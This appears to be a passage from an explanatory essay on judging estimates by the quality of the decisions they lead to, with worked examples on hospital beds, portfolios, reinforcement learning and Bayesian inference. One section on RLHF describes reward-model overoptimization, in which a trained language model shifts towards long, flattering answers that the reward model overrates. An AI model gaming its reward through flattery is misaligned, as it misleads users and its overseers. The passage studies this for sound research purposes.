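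Suppose the true values of three options and the errors in their estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, but the option with that estimate is worth only 0.60 on average. Here $\alpha$ is 0.5 for every option, so the highest corrected estimate also averages 0.60. The correction halves the expected MSE, from 1 to 0.5, but it does not change which option is chosen, because moving every estimate halfway towards the same mean preserves their order. Comparing the raw and corrected estimates by MSE would therefore show a large improvement that does not help a user who only picks the option with the highest estimate.

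The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment under the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, with random errors of up to 19 coins in either direction.

The errors have a standard deviation of about 8.2, which explains nearly all the variation among the nine labels. Estimating the prior from those labels gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.07 and lowers the estimate of 60 to about 49, so the user should take the box with 50 coins. The nine boxes held 45 coins each, so taking the one labelled 60 would have lost 5 coins.

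Finding the prior is difficult. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from and explores choosing, without them, the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still be good enough. Estimating the prior from the options themselves, as in the box example, works better with many options than with two or three. Berman and colleagues also warn that this method can lower the estimate too much when one option really is much better than the rest.

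Another way to remove the overestimate is to choose the winner with half the data and estimate its value with the other half. This makes the estimate honest but the choice worse. For an experiment with two treatments, $n_1$ and $n_2$ participants, a true difference of $d$ and individual outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$, Berman and colleagues give the expected decision loss as

$$d\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}\right)$$

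where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 50 participants per treatment and a difference of half a standard deviation, the expected loss is 0.003 standard deviations. With only half the participants in each group available for the choice, it is 0.019, about six times as much.

Berman and colleagues also simulated 20,000 experiments for each of many settings. Whenever the treatments differed, they recommended choosing by the uncorrected averages to minimise decision loss, although these averages overestimate the winner's value. In settings modelled on a commercial testing platform, the Bayesian correction had the lowest MSE for the winner's value, but the uncorrected averages were still best for decision loss. A low MSE for the chosen option is therefore useful to someone who has to budget for it, but it does not show that the option was a good choice.

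### Investment portfolios

An investor can mix several options instead of picking one, which makes the decision adjustable and much better suited to squared error. A common model of an investor's utility is expected return minus a penalty for risk:

$$U(w) = w^\top \mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

Here $w$ lists the share of wealth in each asset, $\mu$ lists the expected returns, $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the returns, and $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. This utility is quadratic in $w$, so holding the shares $\hat{w}$ instead of the best shares $w$ loses exactly

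$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\hat{w} - w)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat{w} - w)$$

*The Economic Value of Mean Squared Error* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares this loss with the ordinary MSE of the estimated shares. It proves that, for two standard rules that calculate the shares from past returns, expected decision loss rises linearly with MSE if returns are normal and independent over time. With ten years of monthly data on 25 assets, the MSE was 1,663. This is the difference between a term of 1,666, which is exactly proportional to the decision loss, and a term of 3, so the two measures are almost interchangeable in this case.

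Cai and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in four sets of US stock returns from July 1963 to December 2023, using 60 to 300 months of data for each estimate. They also used each measure to decide how far to shrink the estimated portfolio towards a safer one. MSE usually led to somewhat more shrinkage, but the resulting portfolios performed similarly.

This is good evidence for MSE, but it concerns errors in the action and a particular family of portfolio rules. For other methods, the direction of the errors can matter more. Suppose two shares are equally risky and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. Putting an extra tenth of one's wealth into each share has the same MSE as moving a tenth from one to the other, but it causes 19 times the loss. The risks of two similar shares add up when an investor buys more of both, but largely cancel when the investor swaps one for the other.

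Most forecasters predict returns, not portfolio shares, and for returns the link between forecast error and economic value is weaker, as Cenesizoglu and Timmermann's comparison in the previous section showed. Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke report that MSE-based measures often correlate weakly or even negatively with economic value. They derive a risk-adjusted error measure that reduces to RMSE only under quite restrictive assumptions.

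Shared and differing errors help explain the contrast. Suppose an investor divides all their wealth between two assets whose returns have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The best share of the first asset is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2\gamma\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}$$

If both forecasts are 3 percentage points too high, the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ is still right and the investor loses nothing. An error in the difference has a larger effect when the assets are more alike. With a correlation of 0.9, it moves five times as much money as with a correlation of 0.5, and it also causes five times the loss. The MSE of the forecasts counts the harmless shared error in full and takes no account of the correlation. (If the investor can also hold cash, the shared error matters again, because it affects how much to invest in total.)

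### Predicted rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many such programs estimate the expected reward of each action in the current situation and take the action with the highest estimate. They usually fit these estimates by minimising squared error. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) argues that MAE is a better guide than squared error to the quality of the resulting decisions.

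Their argument starts from the inequality above, that the loss is at most $e_c - e_b$. The loss is therefore at most the absolute error for the chosen action plus the absolute error for the best one. Averaging over situations gives an upper limit in terms of MAE, and a looser one in terms of RMSE. Both limits use the errors for the chosen and best actions, not the average over all actions, which can be low because a method is accurate about hundreds of actions that nobody would take.

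The gap between the two limits is widest when one rare case accounts for all the error. In one of the paper's constructions, one situation occurs with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the estimate is wrong by 0.5 there and exact everywhere else, MAE is $1/(2n)$ and RMSE is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A bad choice in such a rare situation can do little harm on average, so MAE is closer to the decision loss here.

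Ayoub and colleagues recommend fitting the estimates by minimising logarithmic loss, under which the best estimate is the mean reward. Minimising absolute error would estimate the median instead. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.1. Their medians are 0 and 0.1, so a program that compared medians would choose the second action and get 0.3 less reward on average. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when the best possible reward is close to the maximum, logarithmic loss can make MAE shrink in proportion to $1/n$. For some problems of this kind, fitting by squared error leaves an MAE of at least $1/(3\sqrt{n})$ with a probability of about 18 per cent or more.

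These are worst cases, so they do not show how often squared error does badly in practice. In the paper's experiments, programs fitted with logarithmic loss could outperform those fitted with squared error, but the only task was balancing a simulated pendulum. The mathematical case for judging estimates of mean reward by MAE is therefore stronger than the experimental case for changing how programs learn.

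### Reward models and the cases that optimization creates

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high predicted rewards. The language model's rule for choosing answers is called its policy.

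The training changes which answers the reward model scores. Suppose developers test a reward model on answers from the original language model. Ninety-nine per cent are ordinary answers with a true value of 3 and a predicted reward of 3.1. The other 1 per cent are long, flattering answers with a true value of 1 and a predicted reward of 6. Training then makes the flattering answers much more common, because they have the highest predicted reward.

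| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering answers | 1% | 90% |
| Average predicted reward | 3.13 | 5.71 |
| Average true value | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| MAE of the reward model | 0.15 | 4.51 |

The reward model is the same in both columns. Its low test error accurately measured its average error on the old answers, but training the policy made its worst errors the most common ones. This is the optimizer's curse on a larger scale, since the policy searches a huge number of possible answers for the highest estimates.

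The more training changes the policy, the more the error can grow. If training makes no kind of answer more than $K$ times as common as it was in the test data, the new MAE is at most $K$ times the old one. Here $K$ is 90, so the old MAE of 0.15 guaranteed very little about the new one. The limit doesn't cover answers that never appeared in the test data. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the original language model. This helps keep the old test results relevant, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

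*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same point more generally: good predictions on the original distribution of questions and answers do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimized policy creates. It concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons between pairs of answers is not enough. That measure already ignores any error shared by both answers, so the problem is not simply the choice of MSE.

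Experiments show that this happens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance as measured by a better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book with the same title as the review, reports that the reward model's score usually keeps improving during training while the actual quality of the answers eventually falls.

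Developers can collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations, with a stronger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and no approach eliminated the problem. The results are encouraging, although a simulated judge may be more consistent than real people.

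*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn far more slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly than from a much less accurate one. This can happen because the policy learns by comparing the rewards of its own answers, and it improves very slowly when those rewards are all nearly the same. Shrinking the differences between estimates is harmless to a health authority that picks the highest, but it can badly slow a policy that improves in small steps.

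## What to use when neither metric fits

An evaluator who cannot justify MAE or MSE can often estimate the decision loss more directly. Sometimes this only requires knowing the range the cut-off must lie in. Other approaches need a few trial utility functions, a utility function with a list of possible states, or a utility function fixed before inference begins. Some guarantees hold even for users whose utility is unknown, but they are much weaker.

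### A plausible range of cut-offs

A manager who cannot name a cut-off can usually rule some out. Flores and colleagues suggest asking which cut-offs are too low, because the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and which are too high, because nobody would demand that much certainty before acting. The evaluator then averages the decision loss over the cut-offs in between.

The calculation needs only two mean squared errors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest plausible cut-offs. Raise every estimate below $a$ to $a$, lower every estimate above $b$ to $b$, and call the result $\tilde{x}_i$. Do the same to the true values to get $\tilde{y}_i$. If a wrong decision costs the distance from the truth to the cut-off, the average loss over evenly spread cut-offs is

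$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i-\tilde{y}_i)^2\right]$$

Flores and colleagues derived this for probabilities, without the factor of 2, but the same algebra works for beds.

Suppose the hospital knows that its cut-off is between 0 and 40 beds. In week five, the need and both estimates are above 40, so all three become 40 and the week adds no loss. B was exactly right in the other four weeks, so its loss is zero. A was off by two beds in each of those weeks, so its average half squared error over the five weeks is 1.6. Dividing by the width of the range, 40, gives a loss of 0.04 per decision. B is therefore better, although its MSE is more than three times A's. But if the hospital raised the upper limit from 40 to just over 43 beds, B's shortfall in week five would add enough loss to make A better.

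Published studies rarely average over cut-offs. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right. Accuracy is the right measure only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which means a single cut-off of 50 per cent. In prostate cancer screening, it would give a missed fatal cancer the same weight as an unnecessary treatment. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, appeared in fewer than 15 per cent of papers.

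To make the alternative easier to use, Flores and colleagues released a Python package, briertools, that calculates scores over a chosen range of cut-offs and plots the loss at each one. They tested it on models of breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about when to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with recommended cut-offs running from 1.66 to 3 per cent.

| Model | Brier score, all cut-offs | Score for cut-offs from 1.66% to 3% |
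|---|---|---|
| Two logistic models and standard XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost adjusted for a 2% cut-off | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model has a much worse ordinary Brier score but an 18 per cent lower loss over the range that doctors use. This is unsurprising, because its developers had adjusted it for a cut-off in that range, but an evaluator using the ordinary score would have rejected the better model.

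The method still assumes that cut-offs are equally likely throughout the range. For probabilities, it also assumes that the loss from missing a case is the same for every user, so that only the loss from acting varies. It suits only independent decisions. If a hospital has ten intensive-care beds and twenty candidates, admitting one patient means turning another away, and the evaluator should instead look at which ten patients each method would admit.

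### A few explicit utilities

When the action is adjustable, the evaluator can try several utility functions and see where the ranking changes. Suppose the manager of our hospital is unsure how much worse a missing bed is than a spare one, and how fast the cost grows with the error. Let an error of $e$ beds cost $e^p$ if they are spare and $r\,e^p$ if they are missing. Method A has three surpluses and two shortages of two beds each, with a total cost of $(3 + 2r)\,2^p$. Method B has one shortage of eight beds, which costs $r\,8^p$. Dividing B's cost by A's gives

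$$\frac{r\,4^p}{3 + 2r}$$

The table gives this ratio for nine combinations. A is better wherever it is above 1.

| Cost of a missing bed, relative to a spare one | Cost proportional to the error ($p = 1$) | In between ($p = 1.5$) | Cost grows with the square ($p = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Equal | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Four times | 1.45 | 2.91 | 5.82 |

A is better in six of the nine cases, but that does not give it a two-in-three chance of being better, because nobody has said how likely each case is. The table is more useful for deciding what to ask next. A manager who is sure that a missing bed costs at least as much as a spare one can cross out the top row. B is then better only if the two costs are equal or nearly equal, and roughly proportional to the error.

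Comparing methods by the ratio of their losses in each scenario takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet. The main weakness is that the evaluator could choose scenarios that favour one method, so it is best to agree them with the user before calculating anything. Reporting ratios also avoids the mistake of averaging losses across utilities with different units.

If the plausible scenarios give different answers, the evaluator can show the manager the errors and ask which set is worse. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, study how well a program can learn a decision rule from answers to such questions, without access to the utility function. The program can only get an expert's judgment of which of two sets of decisions is better overall, across $k$ cases at once.

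Bhatia and colleagues prove that questions about one case at a time are not enough when no available rule gets every case right. An expert can identify a stop sign and a postbox, but those answers don't show which one the program should get right if it can't get both. With $k$ cases per question, the part of the program's excess loss that comes from not knowing the utilities shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. Larger questions are harder to answer, though, and Bhatia and colleagues did not study how much less reliable people's answers become. For the bed data, asking the manager a single question about all five weeks would show which method the manager prefers, but only for those weeks.

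### The largest loss over possible states

Some users know their utility function but cannot say how likely the possible states are. They can find each option's largest decision loss across the states they consider possible, then choose the option for which this loss is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimax regret.

Suppose a clinician knows only that a patient's risk of illness is between 5 and 25 per cent. Without treatment, the patient's welfare is 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. With treatment it is 0.9 either way, so treatment is better when the risk is above a cut-off of 10 per cent. Not treating could lose at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 in welfare, while treating could lose at most 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the clinician should treat. With only these two options, treatment has the smaller maximum loss whenever the midpoint of the range is above the cut-off.

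Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, use the criterion to choose a prediction model and its cut-offs together. They simulate a planner who treats four equally large groups of patients and does not know the risk in any of them. Each group's risk can take 21 values from 0 to 100 per cent, giving 194,481 possible states. In one version, treated patients always have a welfare of 0.5, so the correct cut-off is 50 per cent. The table shows the largest average loss with unlimited data. With no data, it would be 0.50.

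| How the planner estimates risk | Cut-off of 50% | Best cut-off for each group | Cut-off of 50%, if risk never falls from one group to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Straight line through the four groups | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Logistic curve | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Yes-or-no classifier with the fewest errors | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Separate estimate for each group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

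The planner fits the straight line by minimising MSE. Giving everyone the overall average is equivalent to using a line with no slope, so the fitted line can never have the higher MSE, yet its largest loss is greater. Suppose the four groups have true risks of 5, 100, 90 and 0 per cent. The fitted line gives estimates of 52.5, 50, 47.5 and 45 per cent, with an MSE of 0.2147, slightly better than 0.2155 for the average. But the planner treats only patients with an estimate above 50 per cent, so the group with a risk of 5 per cent is treated and the two high-risk groups are not. The average loss is 0.34. With the overall average of 48.75 per cent, the planner would treat nobody and lose 0.225.

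The ranking also depends on the welfare values. The classifier does well when treated patients have a welfare of 0.5, but when that welfare is 0.2, its largest loss is 0.30, twice the largest loss from using the overall average with its best cut-off. In another version, where treatment gives the four groups different welfare, a planner who knows every risk exactly but must use the same cut-off for every group can lose 0.28. That is more than the 0.20 a planner can lose by ignoring the data and choosing each group's treatment by minimax regret. If the prediction model is correct and the data are plentiful, a researcher can publish the estimates and leave each user to choose the cut-offs. Dominitz and Manski show that this approach no longer guarantees the best result when the model is wrong.

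Results for samples of 40 people were mostly close to those with unlimited data. The computation is heavy, however, since each model required about 1.28 billion loss calculations for a problem with only four groups. The larger weakness is that the answer depends on which states the planner considers possible. If the groups are successive age bands, for example, a risk that jumps from 5 to 100 per cent and then falls to zero is hard to believe. Excluding such patterns cuts the straight line's largest loss from 0.34 to 0.08.

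In the bed data, the criterion's choice also depends on which cut-offs are considered possible. As an earlier section showed, A has the smaller worst-case loss if one unknown cut-off applies to all five weeks, so the criterion selects A. If the hospital can rule out cut-offs above 40 beds, B's worst-case loss falls to zero and the criterion selects B.

### Building the utility into the inference

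A Bayesian who uses an approximate posterior can use the utility function to adapt the approximation to the decision, as *Approximate Inference for the Loss-Calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) proposes. Standard algorithms are designed to match the whole posterior, including parts that don't affect the decision.

Their method extends variational inference, which chooses the distribution $q$ closest to the posterior $p$ within a simple family, such as independent normal distributions. Let $u(\theta, a)$ be the utility of action $a$ when the unknown quantity is $\theta$, scaled so that it is never negative. The goal is to maximise expected utility under the exact posterior, which the analyst cannot compute. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives a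 lower limit:

$$\log \int p(\theta)\,u(\theta,a)\,d\theta \;\ge\; -\text{KL}(q, p) + \int q(\theta)\,\log u(\theta,a)\,d\theta$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(q,p)$, measures how far $q$ is from the posterior. Standard variational inference minimises this term alone. The other term rewards an approximation for giving more weight to values at which the action does well. The algorithm then raises the limit in alternating steps:

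1. Start with an action and a standard approximation.
2. Hold the action fixed and adjust $q$ to make the right side as large as possible.
3. Hold $q$ fixed and choose the action with the highest average log utility under $q$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither $q$ nor the action changes.

These steps can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose a nuclear reactor has a 10 per cent chance of melting down. Leaving it on has utility 1 if it is safe and 0 if it melts down, and shutting it down has utility 0.95 in either case. Shutting it down is better, with an expected utility of 0.95 against 0.9. But if the algorithm starts with leaving the reactor on, step 2 removes all weight from a meltdown, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Leaving it on then looks best in step 3, and nothing changes after that. The analyst should therefore start from several actions and keep the result with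 the highest limit.

The result also depends on the zero point of the utility, even though the zero point doesn't affect which action is best. Adding a large constant to every utility makes the second term almost flat, and the algorithm turns back into standard variational inference. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, show that the second term has the most effect when the lowest possible utility is zero. Squared and absolute losses have no maximum, so they suggest calculating the utility by subtracting the loss from a high percentile of the losses seen with standard variational inference.

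They also extended the algorithm from choices among a few options to continuous decisions. In a test predicting how often 1,000 users of a music service had played songs by 100 artists, building the loss into the inference reduced the average loss on unseen data by 1 to 4 per cent. This range covers squared loss and three losses that weight overestimates and underestimates by fixed amounts. In a small standard example about the effects of coaching in eight schools, the reduction was 1 per cent, measured on the data used for fitting. The comparisons held the model and the family of approximations fixed, and the standard method also chose the best decision for each loss under its own approximation. The gains therefore come from changing the approximation, but they are small, and inference took roughly ten times as long on the music data.

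Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, applied the idea to another approximate method, expectation propagation, which represents the posterior as a product of simple factors, one for each observation, and updates them in turn. They add one more factor for the utility. In a reactor example where the posterior had a small second peak at dangerous temperatures, only their version led to the right decision, a shutdown. The three alternatives, including the loss-calibrated variational method, missed the second peak.

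Their systematic test was less favourable. They simulated datasets of 15 observations and scored each method from 0 (always choosing the better action) to 1 (always choosing the worse one). The table shows the results for two of the utility functions they tried, with new cases drawn from the same range as the training data.

| Method | Utility 0.5 for a false alarm | Utility 0.95 for a false alarm |
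|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.05379 | 0.08537 |
| Loss-calibrated variational inference | 0.05378 | 0.08537 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.00007 | 0.00137 |
| Loss-calibrated expectation propagation | 0.00005 | 0.00180 |

None of the loss-calibrated methods differed significantly from its standard version. Switching from variational inference to expectation propagation reduced the loss far more than adding the utility to either method did. An analyst who can use a better approximation should probably try that before adding the utility.

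Another option is to correct the decision and leave the approximate posterior unchanged. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues train a small neural network that takes 20 quantiles of the approximate predictive distribution and returns a decision. The network learns to minimise the loss on observed outcomes, with a penalty for decisions far from the standard one. A new loss requires training a new network but not repeating the inference. *Post-Hoc Loss-Calibration for Bayesian Neural Networks* also makes its correction after inference, and works with any approximate inference algorithm.

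On the same music data, the network reduced the three directional losses by 7 to 24 per cent. For squared loss it overfitted, and with a strong enough penalty it returned the standard decision. It was most useful when the approximation was poor. In another test, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, and the network recovered nearly optimal decisions each time.

These larger gains should be interpreted with some caution, because the network learns from actual outcomes and can correct a wrong model as well as a poor approximation. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that, without the penalty, the network can learn to ignore a linear model when the data are not linear. This may suit someone who only wants good decisions, but it is a problem for anyone who needs the model to explain those decisions.

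### Guarantees for users with unknown utilities

A forecaster who publishes probabilities for strangers cannot use any of their utility functions. Computer scientists have recently studied whether one set of forecasts can be good enough for all these users. Most of this work also calls its measure regret, but compares the user with someone who takes the same action in every period, the best single action in hindsight. That is a much easier standard than the decision loss in the rest of our discussion, which compares each action with the best one for that case. We will call this other measure the shortfall.

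Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, show how to add such a guarantee to an existing forecasting model. The model gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome in each of $T$ periods, and the users' utilities are unknown but bounded. Since every such loss is a mixture of yes-or-no decisions, as an earlier section explained, it is enough to protect users at a fine grid of cut-offs between 0 and 1. The program does this as follows:

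1. Before each period, calculate the shortfall so far for a user at each cut-off on the grid.
2. If every shortfall is within a tolerance, publish the model's forecast.
3. If any shortfall exceeds the tolerance, stop using the model for good. After $t$ periods with $s$ yes outcomes, publish $(s + 1)/(t + 2)$, which is close to the share of yes outcomes so far.

The tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it allows for bad luck early on but not for persistent failure.

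Suppose the model forecasts a 1 in 3 chance every day that the hospital will need its spare ward, but the hospital needs it every day. A manager with a cut-off of 50 per cent keeps the ward shut and loses 0.5 a day, while one who always opened it would lose nothing. A manager with a cut-off just above 1 in 3 loses the most, about 0.67 a day, so the program stops using the model once the tolerance falls below that loss. If it stops after 20 days, the next forecast is 21/22, or about 95 per cent, and both managers start opening the ward.

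Mohri and colleagues prove that every user's average shortfall approaches zero as $T$ grows, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The protection does little harm if the model is right. With $m$ actions, the new forecasts change the probability of any sequence of events by at most $m\,T^{-\alpha}$, where raising the setting $\alpha$ lowers this limit but also raises the tolerance. With two actions, 1,000 periods and $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 0.2 per cent.

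The proof requires users to randomise slightly when two actions are almost equally good, because an adversary could otherwise predict each action and make it wrong. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and its decomposition into cut-offs fails with four or more possible outcomes. Mohri and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate a protected model, and these had a vanishing shortfall on all eight test patterns. But the training used a known decision problem, so the experiment did not test the version for unknown utilities.

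A low shortfall is also weak evidence that the forecasts are informative. Someone who published only the past share of yes outcomes would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee protects users against persistent failure, but an evaluator still needs one of the other approaches to choose between two competent methods.

Research on omniprediction aims for a stronger guarantee. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) describes an omnipredictor as an algorithm whose predictions users can turn into good decisions for many different losses. Users are judged against the best decision rule in a given class, which can use the facts of each case. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves such a guarantee for every bounded proper loss. Its bound on the excess loss depends on how well calibrated the forecasts are and how far they are from the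 benchmark forecasts. Other researchers compare users with someone who could, with hindsight, replace each action with a different one wherever it occurred. According to *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026), with yes-or-no outcomes the total shortfall on this measure over $T$ forecasts can be kept to about the order of $\sqrt{T}$ for all users at once, and about $T^{1/3}$ if their losses are smooth.

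### A model report for the bed comparison

Most evaluators will not need the more elaborate methods. They can still publish the assumptions behind a comparison and the decisions for which its conclusion would change. For the bed data, a report could read:

> We compared methods A and B over five weeks against the number of beds the hospital needed each week, assuming that the records are exact. The main metric, MSE, is 4 for A and 12.8 for B, so A was better for a hospital that adjusts its staffing bed by bed, finds spare and missing beds equally costly, and loses four times as much when an error doubles. The difference of 8.8 has a standard error of 12.8, and A's advantage comes entirely from week five, when B was eight beds short. MAE gives the opposite ranking, at 2 for A and 1.6 for B. If costs are proportional to the error, B was better unless a missing bed costs more than 1.5 times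 as much as a spare one. A was better in six of the nine combinations of costs we tried. If the only choice is whether to open a ward, the Murphy diagram shows that A was better for cut-offs from 42 to 50 beds and B was at least as good for any cut-off up to 40. A hospital that adds a safety margin to the estimates should repeat the comparison with the margin included. Five weeks are too few to justify switching methods, so we recommend recording both methods' estimates for longer, especially in busy weeks.
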